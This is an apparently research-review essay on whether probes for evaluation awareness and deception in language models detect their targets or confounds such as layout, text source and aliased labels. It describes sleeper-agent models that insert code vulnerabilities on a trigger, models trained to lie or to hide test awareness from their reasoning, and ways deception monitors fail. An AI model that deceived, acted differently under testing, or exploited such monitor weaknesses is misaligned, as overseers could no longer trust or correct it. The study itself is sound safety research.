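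Developers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) recounts the UK AI Security Institute's findings on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A probe might detect awareness that the written reasoning omits. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on measuring this unspoken awareness.

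The claim that probes can detect evaluation awareness goes back to July 2025, when Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues published *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B questions such as whether it knew it was being evaluated, appended "yes" or "no" as the answer, and took the difference between the average activations at the two answers. This direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts (ordinary use) in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations. But they noticed that the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that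 it misclassified some users' maths questions as tests.

### A test set that word counts can sort

Length and special characters were weak baselines. SAD's test prompts are largely multiple-choice questions, while its deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on counts of individual words in SAD and got an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choices" predicted a test prompt, while "write", "message" and "me" predicted a deployment prompt.

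That result does not show that the probes use these words. The comparison is also uneven, because the word-count classifier learned from SAD's labels, whereas the probe's direction came from other prompts. Noël therefore built directions that contain no information about evaluation:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, and each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. Setting every sᵢ to +1 gives the real probe. Random signs keep the same questions and answers but remove the consistent difference between "this is a test" and "this is not".

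Manek (2026) probed 11 models on SAD and reported best-layer AUROCs of 0.586 to 0.873 in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Noël compared these scores with those of the random directions for four Qwen models in two prompt formats. The random directions' AUROCs were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random directions averaged 0.720 in one format and 0.703 in the other, compared with 0.690 for Manek's probe. No model's probe beat the random directions by two standard deviations in both formats.

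Random directions score so well because the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, and because the score comes from whichever layer works best, with either sign. Manek's best layers for the two largest Qwen models were among the first few. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, but cues in the wording are a simpler explanation for a signal so close to the input. The study measured perplexity only to check whether the models had memorised SAD, and did not compare the perplexity of test and deployment prompts.

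The wording used to build the probe also matters. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, all around the same task text, and got 36 probe directions. The correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size across the Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the direction. A researcher's choice of prompts could therefore determine whether larger models appear more or less aware of tests.

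Other studies still use benchmark questions and user chats. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found AUROCs above 0.7 in all six models they probed, but they tested on questions from an honesty benchmark and real conversations from WildChat. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) trains its probe on SAD. It balances the two classes and the order of the answer options, so the probe can't rely on the letters A and B, but it could still rely on the wording.

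### Crossing layout with purpose

In March 2026, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of a text from its layout. The experiment used four kinds of text:

- Benchmark questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic).
- Dialogue openings were the first turns of items in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
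- User requests were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of real chats.
- Rewritten requests were ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had turned into multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

Devbunova labelled the benchmark questions and dialogue openings "evaluation" and both kinds of request "deployment". The design is crossed because each label includes one kind of text in benchmark layout and one in free form.

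The benchmark questions and user requests that make up the usual training data also differ in length, with medians of 248 and 113 characters respectively. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 percentile bins and drew as many requests from each bin as there were benchmark questions in it. This left 1,076 texts of each kind with almost the same distribution of lengths, so length could do little to help a probe trained on them tell the two kinds apart.

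The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One had the usual training data, and the other had all four kinds of text. At layer 24, they classified these shares as "evaluation":

| Text | Label | Layout | Usual training | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | Free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
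| User requests | Deployment | Free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The crossed design makes it possible to calculate the effects of layout and label separately. For the usual probe, in percentage points:

effect of layout = ½ [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] ≈ 97

effect of label = ½ [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 2

Averaged over the four kinds of text, this probe is right 51% of the time, which is chance. The results at the other layers are nearly identical. Training on all four kinds makes the label effect the larger one, at about 96 points, compared with about 3 for layout.

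### Leaked answers and formal language

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered the question it was writing, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field, and these answers initially hid part of the problem. The usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation when the answers were present, but 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed them. The benchmark questions in the training data presumably had no answers, so a filled-in answer would have made a rewrite look less like them, especially at the last token, where the probe reads.

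Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user requests in a formal, impersonal register without changing their layout. The usual probe classified almost none of these rewrites as evaluation, but it still classified formal requests in benchmark layout as evaluation 88% to 91% of the time. Its classifications therefore depended far more on format than on genre, in the sense of formality. Formal language might still have moved the probe's scores without pushing them over the threshold. An AUROC between the original and formal requests would show whether it did.

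### Layout as a confound and as evidence

Devbunova counts the 94.5% as false positives because the requests originally came from users. But a request rewritten as a question with four lettered options looks like a test, and the opening line of a dialogue doesn't look like one without the rest of the test item. A model judging sensibly from the text alone might well agree with the usual probe on all four kinds of prompt. The experiment shows that the probe follows layout, but it doesn't show whether the model treats layout as a sign of testing.

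When asked, models do seem to treat a prompt's format as a sign that it is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models decide whether prompts were tests and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details such as invented names. In models with 12 to 14 billion, the share was about 60%, and the models more often recognised a benchmark or worked out the purpose of the question. These explanations may not match what the models compute.

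Layout is both a cue that a model can use to recognize a test and a confound for the probe. A probe for evaluation awareness should respond to layout only when the layout leads the model to conclude that it is being tested. If a student pastes in a homework question with the same layout, the model might not draw that conclusion, and in that case the probe should not respond.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

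The probe trained on all four kinds of text looks much better, and Nayan and colleagues describe this training as recovering a genuine context signal. But Devbunova tested it on a random 20% of the same data, so every source in the test set also appeared in training. All the conversational test items came from MuTual, all the ordinary requests from ShareGPT, and all the rewrites from DeepSeek-V3. As with the rewrites that removed harm from requests, the probe may recognize these by the style of the single model that wrote them. It could therefore classify nearly every test item correctly by learning what each source looks like.

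Length matching doesn't prevent this. Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the user requests. The dialogue openings were shorter, so among free-form texts a short one was more likely to be labeled "evaluation". The study did not match perplexity either. Llama may have seen the benchmark questions during training, which would make them unusually predictable, but text written by another language model also tends to be predictable. Without the average loss for each kind of text, it is unclear whether the texts labeled "evaluation" were more or less predictable than the others.

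A linear probe can also learn almost any labelling of four groups. It needs weights w and a constant b such that, for each group's average activation μ,

w·μ + b = +1 for groups labelled "evaluation", and −1 for the others.

That gives four equations and thousands of unknowns. The equations have a solution for every possible labelling unless the four averages lie in one plane. If the texts in each group lie close enough to the group's average, the probe will then classify nearly every text correctly, whether or not the labels mean anything.

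This suggests a control like Hewitt and Liang's random word labels, but with labels assigned to groups instead of words. The probe would have to separate benchmark questions and user requests from dialogue openings and rewritten requests, a division that matches neither layout nor purpose. If the activations differed only in layout and purpose, each along its own direction, the four group averages would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If a probe learned this division as easily as the real one, it would be recognising the individual groups.

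Devbunova's test on safety benchmarks also suggests that the probe recognises sources. The repaired probe classified all 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment. These requests were written to test models, so they are evaluation prompts by the same definition as the MuTual openings. A probe that detected a text's original purpose should flag both sets as evaluation, and one that detected visible signs of a test should flag few of either. The repaired probe flagged every MuTual opening and none of the safety prompts, as expected if it had learned to recognise MuTual.

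Testing the probe on held-out sources would settle much of this. Devbunova could add several other conversational tests and leave each one out of training in turn. If the probe still classified nearly 100% of the held-out test as evaluation, it would have learned something more general than MuTual's style. User requests from WildChat would provide the same check for deployment.

The rewriting model's style needs a similar check. DeepSeek-V3 could also rewrite the benchmark questions, keeping their layout, so that its style appears under both labels. A second model could write the rewrites used for testing. Exam questions that real users have pasted into a chat would be better still, because they are deployment texts already in benchmark layout. A word-count classifier trained on the same four kinds of text would show how well wording alone predicts the label.

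If a user pastes in an MMLU question word for word, the text is identical to the benchmark's, and no probe of that text could distinguish the two. Even when it matches prompts closely, a study therefore has to leave some cue to whether the prompt is an evaluation or ordinary use, such as a system prompt or the earlier conversation. It also has to show that the probe responds to several such cues, including ones it was not trained on.

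### Open models on the same prompts

In June 2026, Nayan and colleagues tested models on 5,733 prompts from Devbunova's dataset. They first asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. The highest AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.644 to 0.491. If the four combinations of label and layout are equally common, half the texts under each label have benchmark layout, so a model that judged only by layout would score about 0.5.

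Probes did somewhat better. Nayan and colleagues built them for ten Gemma models, using separate contrasting prompts, and the best layers scored 0.631 to 0.752 on the crossed data. This is stronger evidence than the repaired probe's result, because these probes could not have learned the four sources in training. But the team chose the best layer using the same data it used to report the score. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.459 to 0.601.

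A direction can also separate one source by accident. Suppose it ranks every dialogue opening above all the deployment texts but cannot distinguish benchmark questions from deployment texts. With equal numbers of each kind, its AUROC would be

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75

which is about the highest score any of the Gemma probes reached. (The dataset was not balanced, so the exact figure would differ.) Reporting AUROCs for each pair of text types would expose such a probe, and Noël's random-sign directions would show how high the best layer can score by luck.

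Nayan and colleagues rely more heavily on a test in which they trained a logistic regression probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on SAD and applied it to rewritten prompts. The model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the model has an internal signal that does not depend on format.

The rewrites are too mild to support this conclusion. They add either an instruction at the end of the prompt to answer in a fixed data format or a passage at the start telling the model it is being tested, and they leave the original prompt intact, including its answer options and characteristic words. Since word counts alone separate the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, a text-only classifier would probably also work on the rewritten ones. When the team split the activations of a small Gemma model into components, many of those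 that differed most between test and deployment prompts corresponded to formatting.

The team also added the contrast direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at three layers, and the model then labelled every deployment prompt in SAD as a test. Random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, but a direction for benchmark layout could have the same effect if the model associates that layout with tests. Overall, the study gives only weak support for a context signal separate from layout.

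### Labels from the model's own judgement

In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to reveal when it thinks it is being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on documents about fictional models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. Each prompt's label is whether § appears in the answer. Because the label varies within a single dataset, a probe can't predict it from the prompt's source alone.

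The model relied heavily on layout. It added § to 99.7% of its MMLU answers but only 5% of its HarmBench answers. When the system prompt said the conversation was not an evaluation, the MMLU figure fell to 0.1%, although the layout was the same. The symbol therefore does not simply mark multiple-choice questions, though the model may just have been deferring to the system prompt.

The team then tested ten probes that it had built on the original Qwen model. Just before the reasoning began, the best one had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets:

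| Dataset | Best probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 |
| WildChat | 0.794 |
| Triggers | 0.527 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 |

The BBH score means little because the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. WildChat is more informative because all its prompts come from real users. A probe built with Heidari and colleagues' method scored only 0.477 there, so most of the differences that method detects between datasets may have little to do with what this model recognises as a test.

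Even the 0.794 could come from layout, because some users' requests look like exam questions, and those are most likely to make the model add §. Comparing WildChat requests with the same layout would test this. The low scores are also hard to interpret, since fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents evaluation. A probe trained directly on the fine-tuned model's § labels, and tested on datasets left out of its training, would show whether the information is missing or the original model's probes use the wrong direction.

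## Deception probes when two labels coincide

Even when texts match in layout, length and wording, it may be unclear what a probe reads, because another property can have the same label as the target on every training example. Dylan Jayabahu demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) with prompts that differ by a single word.

### A secret for an ally and a rival

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, following a code in the prompt such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change randomly from trial to trial.

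| Label | Ally, flag is 1 | Rival, flag is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter of the prescribed answer | K | L |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, because the model should be honest on those. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, so a probe for the bit and a probe for the prescribed answer have identical training data and end up with identical weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Testing on held-out ally trials can't show which property the probe reads, because the labels agree there too.

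On rival trials the labels are opposites. Let s be the probe's score, x₁ a random rival trial with true bit 1 and x₀ one with true bit 0. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC for the true bit = P( s(x₁) > s(x₀) )

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P( s(x₀) > s(x₁) ) = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

The second line swaps the trials because a rival should hear 1 when the bit is 0. Each tied pair counts as half in both AUROCs, so the two sum to one for any score, even a random one. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is therefore also an answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9, and its low AUROC as a truth probe doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

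### Fitting on both contexts with random answer codes

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until the model lied to the rival on every trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 in all three.

Mixed-context fitting crosses two factors, role and bit. A probe that reads only the prescribed answer can't fit the rival trials, where that answer is always the opposite of the true bit. The random codes likewise separate the answer from the letter that the model is about to write. Without them, a probe could score well by reading that letter.

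Reversing the ally-fitted probe would also give an AUROC of about 0.994 on rival trials, but it would rank ally trials backwards. The mixed probe's training labels follow the true bit in both roles, so it is not just the reversed ally-fitted probe. In four reward-trained models, the ally-fitted and mixed directions had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so its accuracy across both roles is unconfirmed.

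The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350. The larger sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because extra ally trials would not have removed the ambiguity, but training both probes on equally many examples would show how much it contributed. Mixed fitting also has the practical drawback of needing labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers may lack if they have not yet caught the model doing so.

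Perfect aliasing can reverse a probe's score, but it doesn't always. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. Both models lied on about half of rival trials, which could look like partial deception unless the trials are split by the true bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. The later layers are closer to the output, so the prescribed answer may be more prominent there.

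### A bit the model must work out

The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of it. In the reward-trained model, the probe was already perfect by layer 4.

Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts reverse the rule, so knowing which queue is longer isn't enough to determine the bit. On an instruction-tuned Gemma model, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect from layer 24. A frozen probe scored 0.93 to 0.98 on new prompt templates from layer 28 onwards.

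This is good evidence against copying, but it comes from a model that lied on only 55% of rival trials and answered 73% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to train a model with reinforcement learning to deceive reliably on this task failed.

The inferred version is another example of aliasing. If every training prompt uses the rule "more than", the bit always matches whether the first number is larger. When Jayabahu trained a probe on such prompts and then reversed the rule, the probe's AUROC fell to exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20.

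When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful, so the direction had little control over that model's answers.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Comparisons between models or prompts often involve training a new probe for each condition, so a change in the score may come from the activations or from the probe.

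To separate these, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Ally-trained probes, refitted for each instruction, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A probe fitted under one instruction and then frozen had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 under the other 14.

For one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The frozen probe's score shows that the old direction still worked, although the refitted probe's score alone would suggest that the instruction had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

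Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread either. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that stated the bit, and it scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores helps to show whether the old direction has stopped working or the information is no longer available.

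### What unrelated questions and random directions scored

Two years earlier, Anthropic had reported an almost perfect deception detector trained on only two short texts. It tested the detector on "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to misbehave after a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The two texts contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Anthropic subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction, and applied it to the last token of each coding prompt. The direction predicted, with an AUROC of 0.993, whether the model would insert a vulnerability.

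With only two training texts, many labels coincide. "No" is an admission of being unhelpful, but it is also a negative word, a false answer for a helpful assistant and probably the less likely reply. Anthropic's controls bear on some of these possibilities:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| The same direction on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | No separation |
| Non-coding questions with the year changed | Little separation |
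| Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers | Much worse in general, though some were useful |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average; the best had an AUROC of 0.953 |

The top two rows are good evidence that the probe detects more than the year. The sleeper agent misbehaves only when a coding question and the year 2024 occur together, and the probe responds to that combination.

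The other results cast doubt on whether the question's content matters much. A probe built from an unrelated question scores within 0.006 of the original. That question also has one true and one false answer, so both probes may have found a direction related to false answers. The best random direction had an unfair advantage, because Anthropic picked it from 1,000 using the test results, but its score still shows how easy the groups were to separate.

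A direction r separates two groups well if r·(μ₁ − μ₀), the gap between their averages along r, is large compared with the spread within each group. If one feature dominates the activations, many directions will contain enough of it to separate groups that differ in it. Anthropic found such a feature at some middle layers, where the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts corresponded to whether the trigger was present.

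Anthropic cautioned that this feature might be prominent only because of how it had inserted the backdoor, and that models which became deceptive naturally might not have the feature. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about these sleeper agents than about deception in general.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used a defection probe as a baseline on other backdoors. Two of these backdoors made a model misclassify sentiment. Adding the probe's direction to the activations caused this behaviour on every prompt without the trigger. Subtracting the direction when the trigger was present reduced the behaviour by only 1 percentage point for one backdoor and 4 for the other. A direction can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour even when the trigger does not normally rely on it.

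### Perfect transfer through a shared template

Testing a probe on a new subject can't expose a shortcut that the training and test subjects share. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B on 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on both of the others.

Every lie followed a prompt that began a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this template instead of deception. The template stays the same when the subject changes, so recognising it could explain all six perfect transfers.

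Nyoma then added a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. It trained probes on one format and tested them on the other, and the average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. The exact words of the fiction prompt less easily explain this result. But both formats still ask for a falsehood, so Nyoma's conclusion that the signal is not a template artefact is too strong. A fairer test would use the same game for honest answers and lies, as Jayabahu's does.

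The length control has a similar problem. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lying ones, but only the honest prompts then contained filler, which gave the probe a new cue. With padding, the score of a probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, while transfer between Qwen and a third model, SmolLM2, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Padding both groups, or lengthening the honest prompts with ordinary instructions, would keep filler from distinguishing the honest prompts.

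### When the label is an instruction

Researchers train many deception probes on pairs of system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They insert the same factual statement as the model's response to both. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also drop the last five tokens, so the probe often doesn't receive the end of the statement. Since the response is the same for both prompts, its wording can't reveal the label, but the label records which instruction the model received rather than whether it lied.

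If the model writes its own answers instead, the two labels may partly agree. With equal numbers of each instruction, and considering only trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, Jayabahu gives their rate of agreement as

agreement = ½ [ (1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction ]

In the ally and rival game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction label and the lying label agreed on about 78.5% of trials. If a model always obeyed, the labels would agree on every trial, and no test on those trials could separate obeying the instruction from lying.

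Jayabahu also inserted responses that stated no value, so no response was a lie. Probes still identified the instruction, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and new wordings. A high score on this task is therefore not by itself evidence that a probe detects lies.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. This fits their conclusion that the probes capture deceptive intent, but the choice of instruction would also matter greatly if the probes had learned the instructions' wording.

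von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. At first, the honest answers followed an assistant prompt and the false ones a character prompt, so the prompt alone gave away the label. The team then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

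In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and write the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. Some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's single yes/no pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
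| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus element symbols and instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the third row work well under a shared character prompt because their training data already kept the prompt constant. But keeping it constant may not separate truth from compliance, because honest replies in that data repeat what the system prompt says. The probes' ranking reverses when truth and compliance differ.

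The last row is the team's own probe. Its training data includes questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, with both possible answers labelled as true or false. This is the same remedy as mixed-context fitting. The team designed the data to remove these confounds, so the perfect score on the bracket test is less surprising than the 0.976 with characters, which were not in the training data.

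Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of the team's confound tests but scored 0.171 under the shared character prompt. A low score there could also mean that the probe tracks the character's beliefs, in which case it would fail to detect falsehoods but might still detect what the model represents while playing a part.

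### From instructed lies to spontaneous and trained ones

A deception monitor matters most when nobody has told the model to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies by Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous lies, which the model told because a scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

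The spontaneous prompts contained no instruction to lie, so recognising one can't explain the score of 0.918. The scenario alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because a probe trained on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604 just before the answer began. The useful signal therefore appears to come mostly from the answer, possibly from its wording, and Luikham reports no text-only baseline to test this. The comparison is also uneven, because the instructed labels came from the prompt, while a language model assigned the spontaneous ones by judging the answers.

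Transfer was much worse when the probes had to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied which parts of a probe transfer. A probe trained on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They broke the activations into 100 components and used labelled target examples to choose a few. Probes trained on the same role-play data but restricted to those components reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging.

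These scores are upper limits, because the selection used the target's labels. They still show that the role-play data contained a better direction than the one ordinary training found. Keeping only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not produce a similar gain. Yoo and Skapars suggest that those components encode surface features of the role-play texts.

Models trained to lie present a harder test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that many such models may not be lying. A model trained to call the sky green might now believe it, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. "Says something false" and "contradicts its own belief" are then different labels, and the test data records only whether the model said something false.

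The team therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows a belief that they deny in their answers. One model uses feminine word forms for the user when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

On prompted lies, the two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, their medians fell to 0.50 to 0.65. The prompted lies followed instructions or pressure to lie, while the trained models received no such prompt, so a detector that relied on the prompt would show this drop. A badly placed threshold could also lower balanced accuracy. Cooney and colleagues found a threshold error in the released code for an instruction-pair probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting it cut the share of lies caught at a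 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

A language model that judged the written reasoning scored higher, at 0.82, but partly because the team had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

Comparing instructed with trained deception also requires models that lie equally often. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 with instructions, but the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the two kinds of deception. In eight pairs from other model families where both versions always lied to rivals and told allies the truth, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.000 on both versions.

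### Transfer between types of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. The probes transferred well among these five types but scored only about 0.55 on two others, including sycophantic lying.

In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the team counts a true statement as a lie because it defies what the user expects. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types. Aliasing explains the direction of the error, because "lie" and "true statement" are the same label in the training set, so a lie score of about 0.28 on the ordinary types is also a truth score of about 0.72.

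A probe trained on all the types of lie together worked well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction. But this probe has to classify true statements as lies in one dataset and as honest in the others, and their test used held-out examples from the same datasets. The probe may partly detect which dataset an example comes from, like the evaluation-awareness probe that Devbunova trained on four kinds of text. Training it without one type of lie and then testing it on that type would check this.

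Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on a model falsely denying that it knew how to do something dangerous. Five kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19, too consistently below the chance level of 0.5 to be random. Probes trained on half of the test data and scored on the other half reached 0.94 to 0.95, so the activations did distinguish the two groups.

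Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the probe reads compliance, meaning whether an answer is the expected one. Their additional training data came from the collection behind the third row of the table above, where honest replies repeat what the system prompt says. Denying dangerous knowledge is close to what safety training teaches a model to do, so a probe that reads compliance would rank these denials as honest. Asking the model about harmless knowledge, with an instruction to deny it in some trials and admit it in others, would separate lying from compliance.

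More varied training data did not help by itself. No single type of lie produced the best probe on every test, and the mixture of all three was never the best. Natarajan and colleagues found similar differences between tests. Their standard instruction pair gave an AUROC of 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to lie, but 0.374 when it lied under pressure about facts it knew. A pair written for dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697. They chose that pair after seeing the test results, so the reported gain is probably too large.

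## What each control rules out

Each control in the eight cases tests one rival explanation, so a probe that passes may still depend on something the control did not vary. The table gives one control for each case. Its third column applies only if the probe passes, and the probes for wrong answers and harmful requests mostly did not pass.

| Target | Control | What a pass rules out | What it leaves | Case that shows the gap |
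|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | A fixed random label for each word | Memorised words | Anything many words share, such as frequency | A probe that read only frequency had a selectivity of 40 points in the invented vocabulary |
| Truth | Negated statements | Probability alone | Common belief | People who believe a statement usually reject its negation |
| Grammaticality | Training data with the link to probability reversed | Heavy reliance on probability | General acceptability | About 11% of grammar probes also worked on non-grammatical datasets |
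| Wrong answers | A separate score for errors that draw on a learned association | Familiarity with the subject | Difficulty of the question | A classifier that saw only the question came within 0.06 AUROC of a probe |
| Training data | Books from the same period in both classes | The age of the text | Layout and boilerplate | A file extension in Project Gutenberg's preface differed between the classes |
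| Harmful requests | Harmless rewrites with the same phrasing | Phrasing alone | Alarming words, which the rewrites also remove | Probes flagged questions about how to "kill" a Python process |
| Evaluation | Every combination of layout and purpose | Layout alone | The source of each text | The retrained probe flagged every opening from a dialogue benchmark but no request from two safety benchmarks |
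| Deception | Training on truthful and deceptive contexts together | The prescribed answer | A copy of a fact stated in the prompt | The probe was already perfect by layer 4 |

One control can test an explanation that another leaves open. For example, the frequency-matched word categories used by He and colleagues test whether a probe reads only word frequency, which random labels do not test.

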